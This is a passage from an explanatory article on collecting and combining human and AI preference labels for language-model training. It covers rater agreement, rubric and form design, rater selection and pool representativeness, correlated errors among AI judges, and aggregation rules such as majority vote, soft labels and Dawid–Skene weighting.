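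These accuracy figures also set a minimum for agreement. If two people choosing between two answers are each right 92% of the time, they must agree on at least 84% of items. That is well above the 73% among OpenAI's contractors, though the tasks differ. The drop to 61% also means that the same two people changed at least 31% of their answers when given a different rubric. Whoever writes the rubric therefore strongly influences the labels, and a high agreement rate can't show whether the criteria are the right ones.

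Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, found a case where a clearer rubric raised agreement among raters without bringing their scores closer to human experts' ratings. The raters were five AI models from three companies. Han and Kim split each rubric into smaller criteria, found the ones the models disagreed on most, and had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite only those. On a set of news summaries, Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.58 to 0.65. It was 0.57 when the same number of other criteria were rewritten instead, so targeting the disputed ones mattered.

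The rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement on two other datasets, one of medical conversations and one of casual dialogue. Human raters might respond differently, but a team could define "helpful" as "answers every part of the question" and get consistent labels for something narrower than what users mean by the word. Han and Kim's procedure would not correct this mismatch, because it never uses human labels to edit the rubric.

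### Scores or comparisons?

Developers often assume that people agree more when they compare two answers than when they score each one. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, using 33 graduate students and 720 items from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. The students scored individual answers from 1 to 5 and, at another time, compared the same answers in pairs, with the option of preferring neither. Two students judged each item.

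Agreement was similar whether students compared answers directly or scored them. Two students gave the same preference on 59% of items when they compared answers directly, and on 54% when the researchers inferred preferences from their scores. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.40 and 0.38.

However, only about a quarter of the items with large disagreements in one format also had them in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the format than on the item. Chance could also explain this, because two labels are a poor measure of how contested an item is. The students never repeated a format, so we don't know how much the list of disputed items would have changed if they had used the same format twice. A student's preference was the same in both formats on just 60% of items, barely more often than two different students agreed when comparing pairs.

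Another of their results also fits the chance explanation. Pooling the two formats gave each item four labels instead of two but barely changed alpha, which went from 0.44 to 0.45. Among items whose two pairwise labels had been close, alpha fell from 0.72 to 0.55, and among items whose labels had been far apart, it rose from −0.69 to −0.11. (A negative alpha means more disagreement than chance would produce.) We would expect this if many items were in each group because their two raters had happened to agree or disagree, since two more labels would then move both groups toward the average.

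### When a rater would accept either answer

A form can also create disagreement by making people choose between options they find equally reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research use "rating indeterminacy" to describe cases where more than one option is reasonable. They compare forced choice, where a rater picks one option, with a "response set", where the rater marks every option that could reasonably apply.

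Suppose 100 people judge the gold and silver necklace answers. Thirty would accept only the short one, 20 only the long one, and 50 either. If everyone has to pick one and the 50 split evenly, the vote is 55–45 and two random raters disagree about half the time. But only about 12% of pairs contain one person who insists on the short answer and one who insists on the long one. If the 50 all pick the short answer because it is quicker to read, the vote becomes 80–20, though nobody's opinion has changed.

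An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), expresses this as a formula:

O = F(Eθ*)

Here θ* is the share of people who hold each possible response set, E adds their slips, F describes how people who accept several options choose among them, and O is the distribution of choices the developer sees. The researchers prove that even if nobody slips, O is not enough to recover θ* unless the form has an option for every response set. A yes/no question meets this condition if it also offers "maybe" and tells raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

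A better form can partly replace additional raters. When developers in the researchers' simulations used human labels to decide which AI model to trust as a rater, one label per item from a complete form worked as well as three from an incomplete one. In the final version, with 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models, the model chosen using forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen using response sets. That worst-case figure rests partly on assumptions, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices and the researchers had to assume how many people who rejected an option would also have found it reasonable.

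The raters for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments in context, reviewed their own disagreements. Depending on the question, they had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments. After they corrected errors and counted different answers as agreement when they considered them correct at the same time, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from interpretations that the raters accepted as valid. At most 9% fell into none of these categories, though people may be reluctant to call a colleague's answer invalid.

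Many preference forms allow a tie, but a tie can mean that both answers are good, that both are bad, or that the rater can't decide. A developer could ask raters which answers are acceptable and then which one they prefer. This would distinguish mild preferences from objections without discarding either.

### Letting raters talk to each other

When someone changes a label after a discussion, they may have noticed a mistake, found another person's reasons convincing, or given in to the group. The new label is the same in all three cases.

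Correcting mistakes seems to explain much of the change in labels in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), a study of errors in existing datasets. Two experts labeled texts separately, then discussed their disagreements and resolved nearly all of them. Each dispute was between a 1 (consistent) and a 0 (inconsistent), so if the experts had given way at random, about half the changes would have gone in each direction. Instead, 69.3% went from 1 to 0. The researchers take this as a sign that contradictions are easy to miss, and once one expert points out a contradiction, the other can check it. Similarly, Weber-Genzel and colleagues' raters withdrew some of their own reasons after an anonymous review, with little social pressure to do so.

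Discussion can also produce better guidelines. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, had raters discuss disputed items and turned the results into new guidelines. On the most disputed tenth of items, these reduced disagreement by 22.2% when people rated how similar two words were, and by 11.2% when they rated the toxicity of online comments. Items chosen for extreme disagreement usually show less of it when people rate them again, so some of the reduction could be chance. The effect on toxicity may be smaller because guidelines help less when people disagree about values, but two tasks are too few to tell.

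*DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of group conversations about chess puzzles, shows how training can be mistaken for independent agreement. Twelve candidates each labeled 34 messages, then revised their answers after seeing reference labels. Their average agreement with the reference rose from 65.4% to 92.3%. The paper warns that the second figure measures how candidates responded to the reference and should not be read as independent reliability. Some candidates may have understood the categories better by then, and others may have copied the reference labels.

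Training and discussion don't always bring raters into agreement, either. The raters in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) spent a semester learning to label evaluative language, with homework and group discussions, but still agreed too little for the labels to be reliable training data. The researchers partly blame their guidelines, which didn't say clearly whether to label implicit evaluations, explicit ones or both.

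Having AI models hold the discussion might be cheaper, but a preliminary test in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) was discouraging. Two copies of GPT-4o each started from one expert's label and debated for up to ten rounds. They reached the experts' real consensus about half the time, which is roughly what a coin flip would achieve if the experts usually settled on one of their two original labels. When the models started without the experts' labels, they reached a decision on 100 of 110 disputed items but matched the experts on only 21.8% of all 110. Consensus between models is therefore weak evidence that their answer is right.

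A developer has to ask people privately before and after they talk to find out whether they were persuaded. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses a similar design for questions with a correct answer. People choose an answer, read a debate and choose again. Some groups then discuss the question freely, others have to reach a consensus, and others vote without discussion. People answer individually after a free discussion, but groups that have to reach a consensus give one shared answer, which can hide that someone went along without being convinced.

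Discussion, like checking reasons, helps most with errors and unclear prompts. If raters simply prefer replies of different lengths, pressing them to agree will mostly measure who is more persuasive or stubborn. In either case, the developer should keep the labels from before the discussion.

### Choosing raters who agree

The most direct way to get agreement is to choose people who already agree. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants always prefer short answers and 40 always prefer long ones. Two random applicants will agree 52% of the time. If the hiring test uses an answer key written by researchers who like short answers, only the 60 will pass, and they will always agree. The applicants' preferences haven't changed, but the data will leave out those of the other 40.

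OpenAI screened raters for agreement when hiring for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues asked applicants to flag sensitive text and rank answers, then compared the results with the researchers' own judgments, using 75% agreement as a rough cutoff for both tasks. The raters who passed were therefore more likely to share the researchers' standards. This suits a developer who wants raters to apply those standards, but not one who wants to learn what the public prefers.

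The screening did not clearly make the contractors agree more with each other. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same suppliers without giving them the test. Its members agreed with each other about 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group.

Some developers now recruit experts instead. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.50 on law and regulation but 0.35 on the arts. These experts disagreed about as often as OpenAI's contractors did on a different task, though experts may catch more errors than other people.

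Screening raters strictly can't fix an ambiguous item. In *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing*, Elazar, Basmov and colleagues (2020) accepted only crowdworkers with at least 5,000 completed tasks, a 99% approval rate and a perfect score on a qualifying test. The workers interpreted sentences with an unstated action, judging, for example, whether "the young man finished his case" means that he finished pleading it. Three workers gave that item three different labels, perhaps because a case can also be a bag. Agreement over 76 items was low, with a kappa of 0.24, and the researchers agreed about as poorly when they labeled some of the items themselves. They think people settle on one reading and struggle to imagine another, so they suggest discussion, which would let raters hear the readings they had missed.

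Developers still need to exclude people who click at random. They can do so with less risk of excluding minority views by testing applicants only on items with a clear answer, as Nie and colleagues did for ChaosNLI. Someone who fails many of those items is probably careless or confused, which isn't necessarily true of someone who disagrees with the researchers about how long a good answer should be.

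## Does it matter who the added raters are?

A developer that hires only applicants who share its standards is choosing whose judgments enter the data. Even without such screening, the people who sign up for labeling work may be younger or better educated than the people who will use the chatbot, or come from fewer countries. Adding more raters from the same pool gives a more precise estimate of that pool's view, which may not be the users' view.

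### More raters from a lopsided pool

Suppose a group makes up 30% of a chatbot's users but only 5% of the rater pool. On one item, 80% of the group prefers answer A, compared with 40% of everyone else. The share who prefer A is then:

among users: 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 52%

in the pool: 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 42%

Most users want A, but most raters in the pool want B. The table shows what happens as a developer draws more raters at random from this pool.

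| Labels on the item (K) | 95% of estimates of A's share fall between | Majority label is A |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 23% and 61% | 21% of the time |
| 101 | 32% and 52% | 5% of the time |
| 1,001 | 39% and 45% | almost never |

With 25 raters, the developer can see from the wide margin of error that the estimate is rough. Increasing the number to 1,001 narrows the margin, but the estimate is still centered on the wrong number.

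The size of the mistake is easy to calculate:

bias = (group's share of users − group's share of pool) × gap between the group and everyone else

Here the bias is 0.25 × 0.40, or 10 points. It doesn't depend on K, the number of raters, so adding raters from this pool won't correct it. The expected squared error of the estimate is the bias squared plus the sampling variance, p(1−p)/K, where p is the pool's 42%. The two terms are equal at about 24 raters. Beyond that, most of the error comes from who is in the pool, so paying for more raters from the same pool does little to improve the estimate.

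In the formula, a lopsided pool adds no bias on an item if the group and everyone else would split the same way, because the gap between them is then zero.

### Reweighting and recruiting

Survey researchers have long corrected for lopsided samples by giving each person a weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the pool

In the example, each member of the group gets a weight of 0.30/0.05 = 6, and everyone else gets 0.70/0.95 = 0.74. Among 1,000 raters, 40 of the 50 group members and 380 of the other 950 choose A. The weighted count for A is 40 × 6 + 380 × 0.74, or about 520 out of 1,000, which matches the users' 52%.

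Reweighting makes the result less precise, because 50 people now determine 30% of it. The standard error rises from 1.6 points, for 1,000 raters drawn at random from the users, to 2.0. Reweighting is unreliable with the small panels common in preference data. A panel of 20 would contain one group member on average, and 36% of such panels would contain none, leaving nobody to reweight.

Recruiting avoids this problem. Adding 357 group members to the 1,000 raters would bring the group to 30% of the pool with new judgments, instead of counting the same 50 people six times. Both methods assume that the group members who do labeling work resemble those who don't. If only the most technically minded members sign up, neither method will recover the views of the rest.

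Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested reweighting in a simulation. They imagined a population in which half the people are less likely than average to call a tweet offensive and half are more likely. They generated labels for 3,000 tweets and trained a small language model on each of four versions of the data:

| Version | Labels per tweet from lenient raters | Labels per tweet from strict raters |
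|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Strict raters missing | 6 | 3 |
| More lenient raters added | 9 | 3 |
| Reweighted | 6 | 3, each counted twice |

The third version has as many labels as the first, but the three extra raters make the pool more unbalanced. In both unbalanced versions, the model's predicted probabilities were further from the true share of people who found a tweet offensive, and the error grew as the gap between lenient and strict raters widened. Counting the strict raters twice reduced the error to about the same level as with the representative data.

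The models' accuracy at deciding whether a tweet was offensive barely differed across the four versions, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss the bias. The correction didn't clearly help with hate speech, a much rarer label, except on tweets where opinion was close to evenly divided. In the simulation, Eckman and colleagues also knew exactly which groups mattered and how large each was, which developers seldom know.

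### Pools built to be diverse

Google researchers built DICES to study how judgments of safety differ between groups. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. For the smaller set, 123 people in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. They answered 16 questions about topics such as harm, bias and misinformation, and the researchers counted a conversation as unsafe for anyone who answered "yes" to any of them. The larger set has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 judgments from a pool of 173 people in the United States and India.

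The researchers wanted the smaller set to have equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories. After they removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial raters remained. The age bands were less even, with 49 of the 104 raters from Gen Z.

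A balanced pool like this one, with groups of equal size, makes it easier to compare groups, but it isn't representative. Small groups have more influence on the overall average than their share of the population would give them, so anyone estimating national opinion from DICES would still have to reweight it.

An in-house safety expert also labeled the 350 conversations, and five others checked the labels. The expert's label differed from the raters' majority on 34% of conversations, nearly always because the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. With about 100 raters per conversation, chance can't explain much of that difference. Part of it may come from the majority rule, since a conversation that 45% of raters consider unsafe counts as safe. But the difference also suggests that a developer who wants an expert's standard won't get it by adding more raters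 from the public.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe a conversation from these data in which a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Seventy percent of the Black raters called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters. The groups were small, so the 34-point gap has a margin of error of about 27 points, and the researchers picked this conversation as an illustration. Still, a pool with few Black raters could easily produce a majority opposite to that of the Black raters.

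Homan and colleagues analyzed safety ratings of 1,340 conversations from 252 raters. Race alone had no clear effect once they accounted for other characteristics, and the evidence for an effect of gender alone was weak. Combinations of race and gender had larger effects. East Asian women, for example, were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to see a problem. Age also had a strong effect, although the paper describes its direction inconsistently.

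Demographics and the phase of data collection together accounted for about 28% of the variation in ratings. The later phase used different conversations, and phase was associated with the largest differences, so demographics explain only part of that 28%. Letting race interact with the other factors raised the figure by less than two percentage points. Some combinations also include few raters. For example, only ten raters identified as Indigenous, so the estimates for Indigenous raters by education or gender are based on just a few people.

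*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers preferences in general, not only safety. It contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people born in 75 countries and 21 language models. In each conversation, the person wrote an opening message, scored answers from up to four models on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", and continued with the model they had scored highest. The researchers asked people to have some conversations about their values and some about controversial subjects. They matched samples in the United Kingdom and the United States to census figures on age, gender and ethnicity, and tried to balance the other regions. The participants are still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all speak English.

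The models' rankings changed with who scored them. One model fell four places among American participants, another fell seven places in Asia, and a third rose seven places in Africa. Some of this is chance, because rankings from 100 randomly drawn people were also unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that some PRISM participants scored identical exchanges very differently. Rankings varied by topic too, with one model doing well on controversial subjects and poorly in open conversation, and another doing the reverse. Participants wrote their own prompts, so adding different people changed the questions along with the judgments.

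Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. They drew samples of 10 to 100 people from the American participants, had each sample pick its favorite model, and calculated how much the whole population or a subgroup would like that model. Larger representative samples made better choices. Samples of 100 men chose models that the population liked less than the models chosen by 100 representative people.

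Samples of 100 White people made choices that were slightly better for the population as a whole than those of a representative sample, but worse for people who weren't White. A developer who measured only average satisfaction would therefore prefer the less representative panel. Even the most popular model was people's favorite only 45% of the time when they saw up to four models, so most people would have preferred a different one, although 45% is well above the 25% expected by chance with four models.

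### When all the answers are alike

Even a perfectly representative pool of raters can judge only the answers it sees. Zhang and colleagues, who built Community Alignment, give the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular answers, the people who wanted a religious one have to pick one of them, and the data won't show that they wanted something else.

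To find out how often this happens, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. For most prompts, two of the answers expressed opposite values and one was balanced. The opposing values came from two contrasts in research on global values: secular against traditional, and self-expression against economic and physical security. In every country, a substantial share of people leaned toward each side.

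The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely. In English, all 21 leaned toward secular and self-expressive answers, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences. The comparison isn't quite even, because people chose among answers the researchers had selected to differ, while the models could write anything. People might also lean one way if they wrote their own answers.

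Researchers disagree about how similar language models' answers are in general. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that open-ended answers are strikingly similar, whether they come from the same model or different ones. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that any answers to the same prompt will resemble each other, and that the earlier paper had no human answers for comparison. But the 2026 paper also found that changing the prompt reliably makes a model's answers more varied, and Community Alignment uses this remedy.

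Developers usually generate each candidate answer separately, so a model that strongly favors one kind of answer gives that kind every time. Zhang and colleagues instead ask for four answers at once and instruct the model to write responses that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. Although the instruction doesn't mention tradition or security, the share of four-answer sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one answer that emphasizes security rose from 30% to 53%.

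To test whether varied candidate answers help a model learn, the researchers used prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o play a rater who always prefers one value. When the answers were generated separately, even by 21 different models, training barely moved a language model toward that value. When a single model generated varied answers, GPT-4o, again acting as judge, chose the trained version over the original in about 70–90% of comparisons. An AI judge with one fixed preference is much simpler to learn from than a crowd of people, but using the same judge each time isolates the effect of the candidate answers.

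Community Alignment uses human raters from the same five countries, including a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. For the first question in each conversation, raters saw three deliberately varied answers and one ordinary one. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

The answers vary by design, so the dataset probably shows more disagreement than people would have over a chatbot's usual replies. It is good evidence about what people want when they have a real choice, but a developer who wants to know how often users would disagree about the current product also needs ratings of ordinary answers.

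### Do demographics predict a person's label?

Researchers have had little success predicting people's labels from their demographics, although the responses to the lynching conversation might suggest that a developer could do so.

Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, trained a model to predict how each of 5,002 Americans would label social media comments for toxicity. The model had a separate component for each person. The researchers then added components shared by everyone in a group, such as people aged 25 to 34. As a control, they shuffled people into random groups of the same sizes. The model predicted labels no better with the real groups than with the random ones. For example, it scored 62.3 out of 100 for women with real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones.

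The title refers to the mistake of assuming that an individual behaves like the average member of their group. But the model in the experiment had already learned from each person's own labels, so another possible explanation is that knowing the person's group added no information.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested their model on people whose labels it had never seen. They combined five datasets, including the smaller DICES set, for a total of about 147,000 labels from 2,614 people. Some versions of the model used only the text, while others also used the rater's age, gender, race and education. These details barely improved predictions for new people.

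For people whose earlier labels were in the training data, demographics helped the model predict their labels a little, and an ID number helped much more. The improvement from demographics came mainly from people with a unique combination of characteristics. If a dataset contains only one Asian woman in her sixties with a doctorate, that description identifies her, so the model learns how she labels rather than how people like her do.

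Both studies used only American raters and a few broad characteristics, and other characteristics can matter more. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) also found that demographics usually added little, but political affiliation was highly predictive on a set of public opinion questions. In most of the datasets, demographics were less useful than a short description of a person's values, which a language model wrote from some of that person's earlier answers.

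Groups of raters can also differ greatly even when demographics explain little of the overall variation in labels. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analyzes tweets labeled for sexism. Differences between the tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in those labels, leaving at most 8% for demographics and everything else. Yet the odds that raters from Africa would call a tweet sexist were only 6% of the odds for the comparison group.

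The results for individuals and groups are compatible because groups can differ on average even when knowing a rater's group doesn't help predict their answer. Suppose 30% of one group and 36% of another consider a conversation unsafe. The best guess for anyone in either group is still "safe". The lynching conversation is unusual because guessing by race would be right for 67% of its Black and White raters, compared with 52% for always guessing "unsafe".

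Under the bias formula, raising a group from 5% of the pool to its 30% share of the population moves the estimate by 1.5 points when the gap in opinion is 6 points, and by 10 points when the gap is 40. A demographic quota will change very little on many items but reverse the majority on a few, and the developer may not know in advance which ones those are.

Small average differences between groups of raters could also add up in training. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and found that models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently.

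Quotas are a reasonable safeguard against a lopsided pool, but one rater can't represent a whole group. An older Latina added to a panel would mostly contribute her own opinions, so a developer needs many people from each group. The quotas should also fit the subject. For questions about abortion, balancing the pool by religion and politics probably matters more than balancing it by age. Asking raters a few questions about their values would help show whether raters from different demographic groups also hold different values.

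### How many independent raters?

Averaging K raters' judgments divides the variance of their errors by K only if the errors are independent. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, the variance falls only to (1 + (K−1)ρ)/K of a single rater's, because the part that raters share doesn't cancel out. The panel is then as informative as a smaller number of independent raters:

effective number = K / (1 + (K−1)ρ)

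As the correlation ρ rises from 0 to 1, the number of independent raters a panel is equivalent to falls from its full size to one. Even a weak correlation matters in a large panel. When ρ is 0.05, 20 raters are equivalent to about ten independent ones, and 100 are equivalent to about 17. The limit is 1/ρ, so at this correlation no panel is equivalent to more than 20 independent raters.

If the developer draws raters at random from the lopsided pool, their labels are independent evidence of what the pool thinks, but they are all biased in the same direction as evidence of what users think.

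Kohli applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged 1,000 items from each part of ChaosNLI, the dataset with 100 human labels per item. Kohli counted a model's label as an error if it differed from the human majority, then measured how often pairs of models erred on the same items. On the MNLI items, the average correlation was 0.39:

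effective number = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

At that correlation, a thousand models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent votes. The first five of the nine were already equivalent to 1.96. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. A majority vote of nine independent models with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual panel was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model's 71.8%.

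Choosing models from different companies made the raters only slightly more independent. Pairs from the same company had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the most similar pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. On a test of preferences between two answers, the nine models together were equivalent to 2.0 independent votes.

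Calling every departure from the human majority an error is questionable on items that divide people. If humans split 51 to 49 and all nine models side with the 49, the models have agreed on a reasonable reading. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 independent votes, so ambiguity isn't the whole explanation. People also make more "errors" on harder items, so human panels fell short of full independence by this measure too. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which is still about twice the figure for the models. Several of the models are now one or two generations old, so the exact numbers may not hold for current ones.

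### Can AI raters reproduce the spread of human opinion?

A language model can be good at estimating a group's average opinion. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), GPT models estimated how members of a particular group, such as women, would judge a comment's toxicity. A single estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five labels from members of the group. Individual people's judgments vary a lot, while a model gives nearly the same estimate each time.

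That consistency helps a developer who can get only one label, but it also means that more labels from the model add little. The model's remaining error is mostly bias, which repetition won't remove. A developer who has 20 or more labels from a representative sample of people in the group would probably do better to use those instead.

Models seem to be worse at estimating how much opinions vary. As the title of *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) suggests, a model can pick the emotion that most people see in a text without matching how divided people are. The paper also cites 2026 research by Jingwei Ni and colleagues, who tested language models on several tasks and found that they generally struggle to predict human disagreement. *Artificial Hivemind* found that AI judges' scores matched human scores less well on the items where people disagreed most. Part of that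 drop may be statistical, because average human scores on contested items tend to cluster in the middle of the scale, which weakens any correlation.

Developers can try to widen the range of views by having a model answer as different kinds of people. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used public statistics to create demographic groups for each country, had a model write several viewpoints for each group, and combined the resulting answers. They compared the combined answers with real survey results for 28,763 country-question pairs. Depending on the model and the questions, their method's error was 8% to 26% lower than that of an earlier method, which used one model for each broad community.

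The remaining error was large. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the average distance from the real results was about 0.27 to 0.29. For a two-option question, that is roughly the difference between an even split and an 80–20 split. Wu and colleagues used fairly small open models, and stronger ones might do better.

They also found that weighting every simulated group equally worked slightly better than weighting groups by their share of the population, partly because the simulations were less accurate for larger groups. Population weights correct a known imbalance among real raters, but when the raters are simulated, the weights can also amplify the model's mistakes about the largest groups.

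A model may resemble some people more than others, as an unrepresentative human pool does. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared language models' labels with those of people from different regions, ages and genders. When the researchers built the models' profiles from three other datasets, the models were consistently least like men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most like women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. When they built the profiles from the same dataset as the human labels, the closest group varied from model to model, so it would be risky to assume a model stands in for the same group on every task.

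AI raters may be more useful for finding contested items than for settling them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagreed with each other much more on texts that had divided human raters. A developer could have several models label every item cheaply, then send the items they disagree on to a large and varied panel of people. The developer should also send a random sample of the other items, because the models could all agree on many items that divide people. In Kohli's test, the correlation between the models' disagreement and people's disagreement was only 0.30.

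## What happens to a minority view when labels are combined?

A large panel gives a developer many labels for a contested item, but training usually needs a single label for each comparison. Suppose ten people judge the gold and silver necklace answers, and six prefer the short answer and four the long one. The way the developer combines their labels determines how much the result reflects the minority's view.

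### Ten labels under six rules

If most of ten raters prefer a short answer to a long one, a majority vote records only that the short answer won. The record would be the same if all ten had preferred it, and collecting more labels only makes this outcome more certain.

A mean can give dissenters some influence if raters also score how strongly they feel. For example, raters could use Nvidia's scale from −3 to 3, with positive scores favoring the short answer. If six of ten raters slightly prefer the short answer (1) and four slightly prefer the long one (−1), the mean is 0.2, which rounds to a tie. If those four instead strongly prefer the long answer (−3), the mean is −0.6, which rounds to a slight preference for the long answer. The minority can therefore win if its members care more, or if they are more inclined to use the ends of the scale. But the mean doesn't show whether raters disagreed,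 because eight raters with no preference and two who slightly prefer the short answer would also produce a mean of 0.2.

Some developers drop contested items. This removes the majority's judgments as well as the minority's, and it can distort the data if disagreements cluster around one subject. Suppose the same ten people judge 100 items. They all agree on 70 of them. On the other 30, the answers differ mainly in length, and the raters again split 6–4. A developer who keeps only items with at least 80% agreement will have 70 unanimous items and no direct evidence about length. The reward model still has to score long and short answers, so it will learn whatever link between length and quality exists in the remaining 70 items. If the more accurate answer in those items is usually longer, the model may favor long answers, even though most of these raters prefer short ones.

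A soft label records the split as 60/40. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two scores that best fits this label is 0.41. With a majority label, a larger gap always fits better. Ten separate records without rater IDs would give the same best-fitting gap as the soft label. Adding rater IDs makes the separate records more informative, because the developer can then check whether the same four people dissent on all 30 items about length.

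| Rule | What the data contain | What remains of the four dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Short answer preferred | Nothing |
| Mean score | A tie or a slight preference, depending on strength | Some influence on the result, but no sign that they disagreed |
| Dropping contested items | No record | Nothing, and nothing of the other six |
| Weighting by estimated accuracy | Short answer preferred, with near certainty | Nothing, and their votes count for less on other items |
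| Soft label | 60/40 | How many they were |
| Every label with a rater ID | Ten records | How many they were, who they were and how they judged other items |

The four people's disagreement can't be recovered from the majority label, but a developer who keeps every label still has a record of it and can apply any of the other rules later.

### How accuracy weighting works

A majority vote gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed an alternative for medical records, where several doctors may write down different answers from the same patient and nobody knows which is true. If we knew the true answers, we could work out which doctors were accurate. If we knew which doctors were accurate, we could make a better guess at the true answers. The method alternates between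 the two problems. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to combine labels on video clips of people who looked bored, confused or engaged, describes the steps roughly as follows:

1. Guess the correct label for each item from the labels it received, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and calculate each rater's error rates.
3. Work out the most likely label for each item again, taking the error rates into account.
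4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

The calculation in step 3 multiplies several probabilities for each possible answer k:

P(k is correct) ∝ π_k × P(rater 1's label if k is correct) × P(rater 2's label if k is correct) × …

Here π_k is the share of all items whose correct answer is k, and the symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a case in which two raters choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. Category 1 is correct for 20% of all items. When category 1 is correct, the three raters would give the labels they gave with probabilities of 0.75, 0.65 and 0.1. When category 2 is correct, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8. So:

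category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975

category 2: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

After scaling, category 2 has an 89% chance of being correct, although it lost the vote 2–1. This is partly because category 2 is more common. If the two categories were equally common, as the first and second answers usually are in preference data, category 2 would still have a 66% chance because the third rater is more reliable than the other two.

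The method also discounts labels from people who don't read the items. If someone picks category 1 nine times out of ten, whatever the correct answer is, their label multiplies both products by the same factor and so has no effect.

Accuracy weighting works well when there is a right answer. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with twelve raters, two of whom were wrong more often than chance. With five labels per item, majority vote recovered the right label 87.3% of the time, compared with 94.4% for accuracy weighting with Dawid–Skene. Replacing the two bad raters with mediocre ones narrowed the advantage to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points. Much of the original gain therefore came from detecting raters who regularly contradicted the rest.

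### When a consistent minority looks inaccurate

Raters with an unusual preference also regularly disagree with the rest. The method assumes that each item has one true label and, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, that raters' errors are independent once that label is known. Four raters who share a taste for long answers violate both assumptions.

Consider again the 100 items, 30 of which split the raters 6–4 over length. In step 1, the majority vote picks the short answer on all 30. In step 2, the six raters in the majority appear to be right on all 100 items, and the four dissenters on only 70. With two options and equal error rates in both directions, each vote in step 3 has a weight of:

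weight = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

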